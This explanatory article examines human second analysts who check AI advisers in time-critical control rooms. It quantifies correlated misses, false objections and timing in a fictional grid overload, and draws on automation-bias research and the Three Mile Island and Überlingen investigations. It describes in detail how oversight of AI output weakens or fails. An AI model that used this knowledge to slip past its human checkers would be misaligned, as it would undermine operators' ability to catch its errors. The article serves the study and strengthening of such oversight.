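# Human second analysts for AI advisers and operators in time-critical control decisions

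## The people and systems in a time-critical decision

Control room staff manage systems they mostly cannot see, such as power grids, railway networks and chemical plants. They monitor these systems through measurements and alarms, and when a fault develops they may have only minutes to choose a remedy. Computers have raised the alarms and carried out the fastest protective actions for decades. More recently, companies and researchers have begun to build AI systems that propose remedies, such as which breaker to open or which train to hold back. An AI adviser recommends an action or a diagnosis and leaves the execution to others. Some designs also let the AI carry out the action.

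A person with eight minutes left to decide has little chance of finding out alone that the advice they received is wrong. Nuclear plants and hospitals faced a similar difficulty long before AI and responded by adding people. For AI advice, a second analyst is a human other than the decision-maker who assesses the same situation and compares that assessment with the AI's output and the planned action. Whether an AI adviser makes a second analyst necessary, and how that analyst should work, depends heavily on who sees what information and when.

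### An overloaded line

The following example is fictional, but its elements come from the account of grid control in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), compiled with the French and Dutch grid companies RTE and TenneT. In 2025, grid engineers still searched for remedies by hand and checked them by simulation, with little access to automated assistants. The AI adviser in the example is a use case the industry proposed.

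A transmission line's thermal limit is the largest current it can carry without exceeding its temperature rating. Above that limit, the line overheats and expands, and protective equipment eventually disconnects it. The current then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload too.

At 14:00 a storm knocks out one of two parallel power lines. The other now carries 120% of the current it can bear continuously, and its protection system will disconnect it at 14:10. At 14:01 the AI adviser recommends opening a breaker at a nearby substation so that part of the current takes other routes. The staff can also ask a power station to cut its output.

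Mussi and colleagues give every remedy a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. If the deadline is 14:10, the breaker needs two minutes and the power station needs six, the staff must order the switching by 14:08 or the power station by 14:04. A check that ends at 14:05 can still stop a bad switching action, but it is then too late to use the power station instead. Checking can therefore rule out a remedy even when the deadline is some way off.

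During these ten minutes, the AI adviser receives measured line loads, recorded breaker positions, forecasts and maintenance schedules, and it recommends one action along with the loads it predicts afterwards. The operator, who works the controls, sits at the switching desk with the same measurements and a telephone, prepares the breaker command and carries it out when ordered. The decision-maker, here the shift supervisor, has the authority to order or refuse the action. Grid companies' rules assign this authority in advance, either by naming a lead operator for each region or by referring the decision to management. The supervisor reads the recommendation, listens to the operator and answers calls from neighbouring grids. The second analyst, who neither works the controls nor takes calls, studies the state of the grid, simulates the effects of the switching, and reports agreement or an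 objection.

Now suppose the recommendation is wrong because a maintenance crew opened a different breaker by hand that morning and the grid database still lists it as closed. The switching would relieve the first line but overload a second one. The adviser's prediction doesn't show the overload because the adviser calculated it from the database. If the second analyst lets the recommendation through, that is a miss. An objection to a correct recommendation is a false objection. It also does damage here, because the staff may lose the line during the minutes it uses up.

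### When the AI works the controls

If the AI system is itself the operator in the same emergency, people can only approve the switching or stop it. If nobody responds, an AI that needs approval leaves the line overloaded until the protection disconnects it at 14:10, while an AI that acts unless stopped opens the breaker. A distracted supervisor therefore does less harm under the approval rule if the database is faulty, and less harm under the stop rule if the recommendation is sound.

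Both kinds of design exist, at least as plans. Mussi and colleagues describe highly automated railway systems that detect a disruption, choose a new schedule and carry it out, while supervisors review performance and adjust settings such as delay thresholds. For air traffic, they describe a system that would decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace and either recommend the change or make it automatically.

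The power to stop an action is useful only if the second analyst has enough time to check it. If the AI announces the switching at 14:01 and performs it at 14:02, an analyst who needs three minutes for a simulation cannot finish before the switching happens. The designers could have the AI wait until 14:08, the last time to decide, but then there would be no time for a second attempt if a breaker failed. Reversing the action afterwards may not work either, since some grid equipment needs a cooldown period before staff can switch it again.

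### Four ways to place a second analyst

A control room can do without a second analyst and have the supervisor and whoever works the controls check the AI themselves. This requires no extra coordination and makes it clear who decides. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the overseer as a role, so one person can both use a system and oversee it, like a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool and overrides its wrong outputs. The weakness of this arrangement in the grid case is that the supervisor has other work to do in the same ten minutes and has already read the AI's answer.

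Another option is a second analyst who receives the AI's recommendation at 14:01 and looks for faults in it. The review is quick because there is only one action to test. It is also a primed check, meaning that the reviewer already knows the answer under examination. The reviewer focuses on the breaker that the AI named and may never consider the power station, which might have been the better remedy.

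An independent first assessment keeps the AI's recommendation from priming the second analyst. The analyst starts at 14:00 from the alarm and the measurements, with the AI's output hidden, and records a diagnosis and a preferred action before comparing them with the recommendation. Since the analyst works while the AI is computing and the supervisor is reading, this need not take longer than a review. Agreement means more when two parties reached it separately. Disagreement is harder to handle, because at 14:04 the supervisor may have two different answers and four minutes to choose. Both answers may be sound, since a congested grid often has several adequate remedies. The control team needs a rule for what counts as an objection, since "I would have done something else" is a much weaker finding than "this will overload the next line".

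The cheapest way to have a second analyst is to keep one on call, perhaps for several control rooms. In the example, the supervisor telephones at 14:02, the analyst answers at 14:03, and the briefing ends at 14:05, too late to use the power station as a remedy. The briefing will probably include the AI's recommendation, which would make the analyst's review a primed check. Someone must also decide to call, and with the faulty database nothing looks wrong, so the supervisor has no reason to.

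### Independence, qualification and authority

An expert's independence, qualifications and ability to step in are separate properties, and a control room can have any one of them without the others.

Independence is the degree to which one checker's errors are unrelated to another's. A second person does not guarantee it. If the second analyst runs a simulation on the same database as the AI adviser, both will make errors because of the stale breaker record. Independence can also fail when the analyst's simulator and the adviser use the same simplified model of the grid, or when the analyst's promotion depends on the supervisor who wants a quick approval. When checkers err on the same cases more often than chance would produce, their errors are correlated, and adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. In the grid case, the useful source is the maintenance crew's log or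 a call to the crew.

Separate qualification means that the checker has been trained and tested specifically for checking. A colleague from the next desk who holds an operator's licence and works the problem from scratch may be fairly independent, but may never have practised finding the flaw in a plausible recommendation. A separately qualified engineer who sees the AI's answer first has that training but is less independent. One long-standing attempt at a separately qualified post is the shift technical advisor, an engineer whom US nuclear plants have had to provide on shift since 1980 to advise the crew in abnormal events. A person who serves as both a licensed operator and the checker or adviser has a dual role.

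A second analyst may have the right to advise, to veto, or to act. The supervisor can ignore advice. A veto stops the breaker command, but an overloaded line keeps heating after the refusal, so a veto needs a rule for what happens next. A right to act would let the analyst order the power station down without the supervisor, but the two might then send contradictory commands to the same grid. Gaube and colleagues list competence and authority separately in their template for documenting oversight, and they warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. When they applied the template to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers, they found a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person relies on the other. Adding a second analyst can have the same effect in a control room if the supervisor starts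 to check less.

### Automation bias and the loss of practice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. In the grid case, the supervisor orders the switching because the screen recommends it, and never looks at the other line because no warning appears beside it. Experimenters have measured both forms of the bias in people who receive AI advice.

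The conditions that produce such errors were known well before the experiments on AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and aircraft, explains why the operator of an automatic system is badly placed to check it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, including the abnormal situations that nobody could specify. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

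Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who has spent years watching may have become inexperienced, and takes control when something is already wrong and the task is harder than usual. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often and learn only when they see the results of their own decisions. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need context, and on manual plants they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. The grid emergency lasts ten minutes, so an on-call analyst who joins by telephone at 14:03 starts without that feel and has no time to acquire it.

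Monitoring is no easier. Citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is working well. The computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can follow. At most the person can judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge called the monitor's job an "impossible task".

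How far Bainbridge's 1983 objection applies to AI advisers depends on what the human checks. Nobody can retrace a large neural network's computation in three minutes, so the objection to that kind of check is stronger now than it was in 1983. But the second analyst in the grid case only needs to test the proposed switching action. That takes a single simulation, while finding a good action means searching a very large set of possible ones. In work of this kind, a slower human can usefully check a faster machine, provided the simulation starts from correct data. Medical diagnoses and judgements about an unfamiliar fault often cannot be tested so quickly, and there the objection keeps most of its original force.

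Bainbridge's paper is an argument that cites studies, and some of the support is thin. For example, the finding that a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still decided for themselves and the checking added to their workload, came from a talk at a 1980 symposium. Bainbridge proposed giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice, and designing computers to decide by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if that makes them less efficient. Bainbridge also expected the most reliable automatic systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely. A second analyst who sits beside a good AI adviser and almost never finds a fault is in much the same position.

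### How often AI models guess

The need for checking also depends on what an AI adviser does when it has no reliable answer. If it reports this, the staff know they must solve the problem themselves, but if it gives a wrong answer in the same confident format as a right one, they have to discover the error.

One current measure is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in which Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tests their factual knowledge in fields such as health, law, engineering and software. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. In late October 2026 the three lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6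 Astra on an earlier version of the test.

These percentages are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives no partial answers, a rate of 50% means that it answers 20 of the remaining 40 wrongly and declines the other 20. A quarter of the answers the user receives are then wrong. At 4%, the user receives one or two wrong answers, about one in forty. The choice of model can therefore change the second analyst's workload several times over.

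The figures also change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 92%, and accuracy rose by four points between the two models. The firm revised the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy, so the September rates are not exactly comparable with later ones.

The test measures recall of facts, while an adviser in a grid control room would work from live measurements, so none of these rates predicts how often a switching recommendation will be wrong. They measure a model's tendency to answer when it should abstain, and a control room choosing an adviser has good reason to ask about that. A low rate would not have helped with the maintenance crew's breaker, because the adviser in that case was not guessing but calculating correctly from an out-of-date record.

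## What a second check can gain, calculated

A second analyst adds protection only against the wrong recommendations that the first person would have let through. Suppose the AI adviser in a grid control room makes 10,000 recommendations and gets 200 of them wrong. The operator checks each one before preparing the breaker command and misses 30% of the errors, so the staff act on 60 wrong recommendations. A second analyst who also misses 30% of the errors will catch some of those 60, but fewer if the two tend to miss the same errors. These round figures are for illustration, and a control room can substitute its own measured rates.

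### The chance that both miss

Let p₁ be the operator's miss rate and p₂ the analyst's, counting only cases where the AI is wrong. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss an error is p₁ × p₂, which here is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they tend to miss the same errors, the chance is higher by the covariance of their misses.

The covariance is hard to interpret by itself, because its size depends on how often each person misses. Dividing it by the two standard deviations removes that dependence. For an event that either happens or doesn't, with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). The quotient is the correlation of the misses, φ, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when two people with the same miss rate always miss the same errors. Turning the division around gives the formula:

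P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

With both miss rates at 30%, the square root is 0.21, so at φ = 0.5 the operator and the analyst both miss 9% + 10.5% = 19.5% of the AI's errors. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and acted on is 0.60% with the operator alone. Adding an independent analyst reduces it to 0.18%, and adding an analyst at φ = 0.5 reduces it to 0.39%.

When the two miss rates are equal, the gain is proportional to 1 − φ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. An employer who tested the analyst alone would not notice, because the analyst misses 30% of errors either way. The difference appears only among the errors the operator has already missed, of which an independent analyst catches 70% and the correlated one 35%.

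A value of 0.5 is high but realistic. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports values between 0.35 and 0.56, depending on the texts, for two detectors of AI-written text from the same developer. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic images, the correlation between people and AI models in which images they judged correctly was only about 0.3. The correlation between two people at neighbouring desks, with the same training and screens, could be inside or outside this range.

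The formula also needs the right miss rates. An analyst who misses 30% of errors on average may still miss every error of one type, such as those from a database that the analyst and the AI share.

### False objections and lost time

Now suppose the operator accepts all 9,800 correct recommendations, but the analyst objects to 5% of them. The analyst then raises 490 false objections.

| Per 10,000 recommendations | Operator alone | With an independent analyst | With an analyst at φ = 0.5 |
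|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations acted on | 60 | 18 | 39 |
| Extra errors caught | 0 | 42 | 21 |
| False objections | 0 | 490 | 490 |
| False objections per extra catch | none | about 12 | about 23 |

This analyst is fairly good, with a catch rate of 70%. Yet when the analyst objects to something the operator has accepted, the objection is right only 42 times in 532, or 8% of the time, because the AI is usually right and even a small rate of false objections applies to many cases. This percentage falls further as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI were wrong 0.2% of the time, the same analyst would raise about 119 false objections for every extra error caught.

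Designers of automatic warnings have long had this problem. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that when the dangerous condition is rare, most warnings are false even if the detector is very sensitive, and operators then often respond slowly or not at all. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots watched for conflicting air traffic while doing a steering task, and complied less with an alert that gave more false alarms. Unlike an alarm, a human analyst can give a reason that the supervisor can judge, but a supervisor who has heard eleven mistaken objections may still not listen carefully to the twelfth.

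In office work, the main drawback of a check is the labour it takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example where an AI reviewer can look up each of nine lines in a draft at three minutes a line, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking everything takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average when the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. In a control room, the labour hardly matters because the analyst is on shift anyway, but the check may delay action until it is too late.

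Suppose a late action does as much harm as a wrong one, because either way a line disconnects and its current overloads the neighbouring lines. The independent analyst prevents 42 wrong actions per 10,000, so the check does more harm than good if waiting for the analyst raises the chance of a late action by more than 0.42 percentage points. At φ = 0.5, the limit is 0.21 points. If a late action does only a tenth as much harm as a wrong one, both limits are ten times higher.

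False objections use up this allowance quickly, because the supervisor has to deal with each one before acting. Even if the checks themselves cause no delay, the second check gains nothing once more than about one in 12 false objections pushes the action past the deadline. At φ = 0.5, the threshold is one in 23.

How long the checks take also matters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for human review of automated actions, requires the decision window to be longer than a competent reviewer needs, and proposes comparing the window with the median review time. The median is too lenient for the grid case, where the supervisor has seven minutes between the recommendation at 14:01 and the 14:08 deadline for the switching decision. If the supervisor always waited for an analyst whose checks usually take four minutes but run past seven once in a hundred times, the chance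 of a late decision would rise by one percentage point, more than double the allowance.

The supervisor can avoid this by acting at 14:08 whether or not the analyst has finished. An unfinished check then gives no benefit but does no harm. If nine checks in ten finish in time, the gain falls only from 0.42 to 0.38 percentage points.

This rule does not help when an objection comes after the alternatives have expired. If no other remedy is left, the overloaded line disconnects at 14:10, and the staff's inaction does as much harm as the wrong action would have. To have its full value, a check must finish by 14:04, the power station's decision deadline. An analyst who starts from the AI's recommendation at 14:01 has three minutes, and one who starts from the alarm at 14:00 has four.

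### How readily to object

An analyst who requires stronger evidence before objecting raises fewer false objections but misses more errors. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off by treating every case as producing some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Wrong recommendations produce more of it on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. O'Brien and Feldman's *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks* gives the example of a person 5 feet 6 inches tall, who could be a man or a woman. The analyst objects when the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the analyst can tell the groups apart, wherever the threshold lies.

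An analyst who catches 70% of errors and objects to 5% of right recommendations has a d′ of about 2.2. If the analyst raises the threshold and objects to only 1% of right recommendations, the theory predicts a catch rate of about 44%. If misses are independent, the higher threshold reduces extra catches from 42 to 26 per 10,000 recommendations and false objections from 490 to 98, which is fewer than four per extra catch.

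Which analyst is better depends on how much time there is to act. If one false objection in ten makes the action late, the first analyst prevents 42 wrong actions but causes 49 late ones, which is worse than having no analyst. The stricter analyst prevents 26 and causes about 10. Under time pressure, a stricter standard for objecting can therefore be better, even though it lets more errors through.

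Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied the same trade-off for a person who works with an automatic alarm, as in a cockpit or a power plant control room. The machine and the person watch noisy, partly correlated sources of information. When the alarm sounds, the person may examine the data and confirm or reject it. Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the machine alone the best balance of detections and false alarms, but Sorkin and Woods calculated that this setting is not the best for the machine and the person together. The joint result depends strongly on how the person responds to alarms, and setting the threshold to suit the person's workload can improve it a lot. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, the pair outperforms the person alone only when the machine's false alarm rate is fairly low.

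Sorkin and Woods presented an analysis, which leaves open whether people behave as it predicts. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) varied how much the information available to a person overlapped with that available to the alarm. The person and alarm together became less accurate as the overlap grew. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, which Elvers and Elrif considered more typical of real systems.

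Whether people combine two sources is also uncertain. If a person combines independent sources perfectly, the squares of the sources' d′ values add up to the square of the person's d′. O'Brien and Feldman had participants judge from four gauges whether a system was failing, with advice from an automated expert that was sometimes less reliable than the gauges and sometimes more. Accuracy rose with the quality of the advice in a way that ruled out participants using only the gauges or only the expert, but the data could not show whether they combined the two or followed whichever was better. This matters for a supervisor who hears from both an AI and an analyst, because someone who only follows the better source is no more accurate than that source.

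Signal detection theory also treats each case as one yes-or-no decision. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, found the theory incomplete for air traffic controllers, who sometimes act before an alert appears and sometimes wait after one until they know more. An analyst in the grid emergency may likewise spend a minute calling the maintenance crew before objecting. The extra information raises d′, but the call uses one of the seven minutes available.

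### Why checkers trained apart miss the same cases

Keeping two checkers apart does not make φ zero. Software engineers learned why when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the versions' outputs by vote. They had hoped the versions would fail independently, roughly as hardware components do when they wear out.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, shows why separately written programs usually don't fail independently. For each input, some proportion of all the programmers who could have written the program would write a version that gets it wrong, and this proportion measures how hard the input is. Two programmers picked at random work separately, so the chance that both fail on a given input is that proportion squared. Averaged over all inputs, this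 chance equals the average failure rate squared plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so failures are independent only in that case.

Their illustration uses two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of throws. The actual figure is 26%, the average of 16% under the first condition and 36% under the second. The coins are correlated only because they share a condition, not because one affects the other.

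The same reasoning applies to people checking an AI. Suppose 150 of the adviser's 200 errors are easy to spot, and every checker misses 10% of them, while the other 50 are hard, and every checker misses 90%. Each checker misses 30% overall, as before. Two checkers who have never met both miss 1 or 2 of the easy errors and about 40 of the hard ones, so the staff act on about 42 errors, compared with 18 if the checkers' misses were independent. The correlation φ between their misses is 0.57, entirely because some errors are harder to spot than others.

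A third checker of the same kind would reduce the 42 errors only to about 37. If the supervisor followed the majority of the three instead of stopping at any objection, the staff would act on about 53, hardly better than the 60 that one checker lets through. Majority voting does badly because most checkers miss the hard errors. Eckhardt and Lee found that adding versions can make a voting system worse if more than half of programmers would fail on certain inputs. In another of their examples, it took 17 versions to reach the reliability that engineers would expect from five if they assumed independent failures. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice and chose distributions they considered plausible, so the 17 is only an illustration.

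Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that one correlation number could describe how several versions fail together. One number is enough for two checkers, because φ and the two miss rates determine the chance that both miss, but it is not enough for three or more. Even for two, φ depends on the mix of cases, so a value measured in a control room on routine days may be too low for a storm, when more of the errors are hard to catch.

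### Checkers who differ on purpose

When every checker finds the same cases hard, one remedy is to choose checkers who find different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to software versions that teams build with deliberately different methods. They showed that this diversity makes joint failures less likely, and that two versions can in theory fail together even less often than independent ones would.

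A specialist now replaces the second analyst for the same 150 easy and 50 hard errors, and misses 60% of the easy ones but only 20% of the hard ones. The specialist misses half of all the errors and looks clearly worse than the original analyst when tested alone. But only 9 easy and 9 hard errors get past both the operator and the specialist, so the staff act on 18 errors, compared with 42 when the second analyst resembles the operator. An employer who compared the two analysts only by their overall scores would therefore hire the wrong one.

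Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this argument to doctors who read breast X-rays with a computer that marks suspicious areas. They observed that a program that was especially good at detecting the cancers doctors find hardest could be very useful even if it was much weaker on most others. The calculation holds only if the computer's marks don't influence the doctor's judgment, and they were not confident that doctors would manage this even when told to read the film first. If the marks do influence the doctor, the doctor's and computer's errors can be correlated for reasons other than the difficulty of the case. The same is true in a control room when the second analyst is primed before checking.

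Different training, methods or data can make two checkers differ. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the example of aircraft with several instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical principles. In the grid case, the analyst could read the maintenance crew's log while the AI reads the database. Training everyone on the same past faults reduces these differences. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off for software, where testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

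### When automation does the checking

All these calculations treat the analyst's miss rate as fixed. But checking is a skill, and Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people lose the skills automation leaves them no reason to use. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) turns this argument into a model.

In the model, an organisation checks for one type of error with both an automated tool and people. The squares of their d′ values are added, which assumes that the two sources of evidence are independent. The false alarm rate is fixed at 5%. Staff lose 15% of their skill each period. Management can restore it by leaving part of the routine checking to people, which is slower, or by paying for training. Management anticipates the loss of skill, bears the full cost of every missed error, and chooses the combination of practice, training and misses with the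 lowest total cost.

Sometimes the tool stops working and contributes nothing. If it is working in one period, there is a 3% chance that it will be down in the next, and if it is down, there is an 88% chance that it will still be down in the next. Over the long run it is unavailable a fifth of the time.

The result follows from diminishing returns to evidence. When the tool is very good, extra human skill prevents few extra misses while the tool works, so management buys less of it, even though nobody in the model is careless or short-sighted. The effect requires that people's skill contributes to detection while the tool works. If their skill mattered only during outages, a better tool would not by itself make it less valuable. The effect also requires either a false alarm rate above about 2.3% or a tool that finds at least half of the errors with only untrained people to help.

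Gan and Gan calculated the outcome for three tools, each after a long period without an outage:

| Tool | Routine work kept as practice | Errors detected, tool working | Errors detected, start of outage | Errors detected, ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the best tool fails, staff who relied on it initially do little better than people without special training, who would detect about 13%. Management resumes training and practice at once, and most of the gap has closed after ten periods, but that is too late for an emergency that lasts ten minutes. If the second analyst in the grid case relied on the best tool and it failed during the storm, the analyst's detection rate would be 21.5%. The analyst would catch about 13 of the operator's 60 misses instead of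 42, and would raise about 38 false objections for each extra catch.

The best tool is still the best choice on average. Over a long history of working periods and outages, the organisation that uses it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest tool. During outages, however, the organisation with the best tool misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest. An organisation that minimises its average losses will therefore accept a weak human reserve, and one that wants a stronger reserve has to require it separately. In the model, requiring staff to always be able to detect at least half of the errors without the tool does not raise the organisation's costs with the two weaker tools, but raises them by about 15% with the best one.

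Accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% during an outage also raises detection with the best tool from 21.5% to 50.6%. The higher rate suits work that can wait, because staff can recheck every flagged item. In the grid case, it would mean objecting to one in five correct recommendations, with minutes to resolve each objection.

An organisation also cannot rely on training that starts after the outage begins. In a separate example, staff lose 10% of their skill per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To avoid falling below the required level before then, they need 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required skill when the outage begins.

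Gan and Gan's parameters are illustrative, not estimated from data. They cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found fewer growths after AI came into routine use than before, but acknowledge that it does not isolate loss of skill as the cause. Some of their simplifications make the model optimistic for a control room. If people and the tool tend to miss the same errors, together they detect fewer than the model predicts. The model also leaves out automation bias, response time and the person's grasp of the current situation. It assumes that the organisation knows when its tool has failed, whereas in the grid case nobody knows that the breaker record is wrong.

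An organisation can test its staff by having them check a mix of sound cases and planted errors without the tool, but the test needs to be large. With 100 planted errors and 100 sound cases, the standard error of the measured d′ is about 0.25, which is too large to detect the loss of skill over one period in the model. Raising the number of sound cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16. To see a slow decline, managers would have to pool many people's results or compare tests several periods apart.

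## Accident investigations where a second opinion was missing, late or in conflict

The calculations so far assume that the second analyst is present, finishes in time and is listened to. Accident investigators have found examples of each assumption failing. None of the accidents below involved AI in today's sense, but in all of them people under time pressure acted on a wrong reading of their instruments or on conflicting instructions.

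### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to relieve it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

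Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running. He missed two lights, one hidden under a yellow maintenance tag, showing that valves on the pumps' lines were closed. The crew found and opened those valves within about eight minutes, but they misunderstood the state of the relief valve for much longer. Its panel light had gone out, so they thought it had closed, but the light showed only whether the control system was signalling the valve to open. The pipe behind the valve was hot, which they blamed on a small leak they already knew about. A gauge showed a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank below the relief valve. The crew had learned to avoid overfilling that tank, so they cut back the separate emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

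The superintendent of technical support came in at about 4:45 and was as puzzled as the crew by the combination of high water level and low pressure. At about 6:20, a supervisor who had come in for the next shift suspected the relief valve and had the crew shut a backup valve on the same line, which stopped the leak about two hours and twenty minutes after it began. By then the top of the core was out of the water and overheating. Because the crew did not promptly replace the lost water, much of the core melted afterwards.

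The core stayed covered with coolant for nearly two hours, and closing the backup valve takes moments, so there was plenty of time for a correct diagnosis. A second analyst who had no part in the first diagnosis could have asked at any point in that time whether the relief valve was really shut.

Whether a second analyst would have helped depends on who it was, though. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that deficient training had left the operating staff, including engineers and supervisors, unprepared. An analyst with the same training would probably have trusted the same light. The supervisor at 6:20 had a fresh view of the situation, but so did the superintendent at 4:45, so a newcomer improves the odds of a correct diagnosis but doesn't guarantee one. US regulators responded by requiring a shift technical advisor,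 who would already be in the plant when an accident began.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic system that tracks nearby traffic and, if a collision threatens, directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The times below are in UTC and come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's federal air accident investigators.

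The control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. Two controllers were on the night shift, and at about 21:15 one of them left to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Normally, one controller talks to the aircraft while the other plans ahead and warns if two routes will cross without enough separation. The remaining controller did both jobs and the supervisor's. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen airport on a different radio frequency, which meant moving back and forth to the next desk.

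Technicians were reorganising the centre's systems that night. Their work had disabled the visual conflict alert on the controller's screen and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on the backup telephone, which was faulty.

| Time | Event | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev crew contacts Zurich, flying at the same altitude as the Boeing | 5 min 21 s |
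| 21:33:24 | A conflict alarm goes off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe | 2 min 8 s |
| 21:33:36 | Karlsruhe begins telephoning Zurich; eleven attempts fail | 1 min 56 s |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic | 50 s |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend | 43 s |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | 36 s |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb instruction | 33 s |
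| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend | 29 s |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent; the controller does not hear it | 13 s |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb faster; the copilot points this out | 8 s |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide | 0 |

A second controller at the planning desk would have had more than five minutes to notice two aircraft at the same altitude on crossing routes, and one early instruction to either crew would have been enough to keep them apart. An assistant with no air traffic control qualification, several technicians, a coordinator and a system manager were in the room. But nobody had told the controller on duty what the coordinator and the system manager were there to do, and he assumed the system manager had gone home.

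The controllers in Karlsruhe were in a much better position to check because they had their own radar display and a working alarm. They recognised the danger two minutes before the collision. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first, and they could not reach him. A second analyst at another site therefore needs a working phone line and a rule for what to do when nobody answers.

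The Tupolev's copilot came even closer to the role of second analyst. He was sitting behind the pilots and had no official duties on that flight. Three seconds after TCAS directed the crew to climb, he pointed out the instruction. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped steepening, but the controller repeated his order and the crew continued down. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

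The crew had no clear rule for this conflict. One passage in the Tupolev's flight manual put visual lookout and obedience to controllers above TCAS, while another prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. International rules were similarly inconsistent, warning pilots against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory but letting them use their best judgement. The crew had also not practised with TCAS in a simulator. The BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the systemic causes. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately.

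Under the rule that followed, pilots must follow a TCAS climb or descend advisory even if a controller orders the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilot website Code7700, notes that crews trained in the United States already did this and that the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees.

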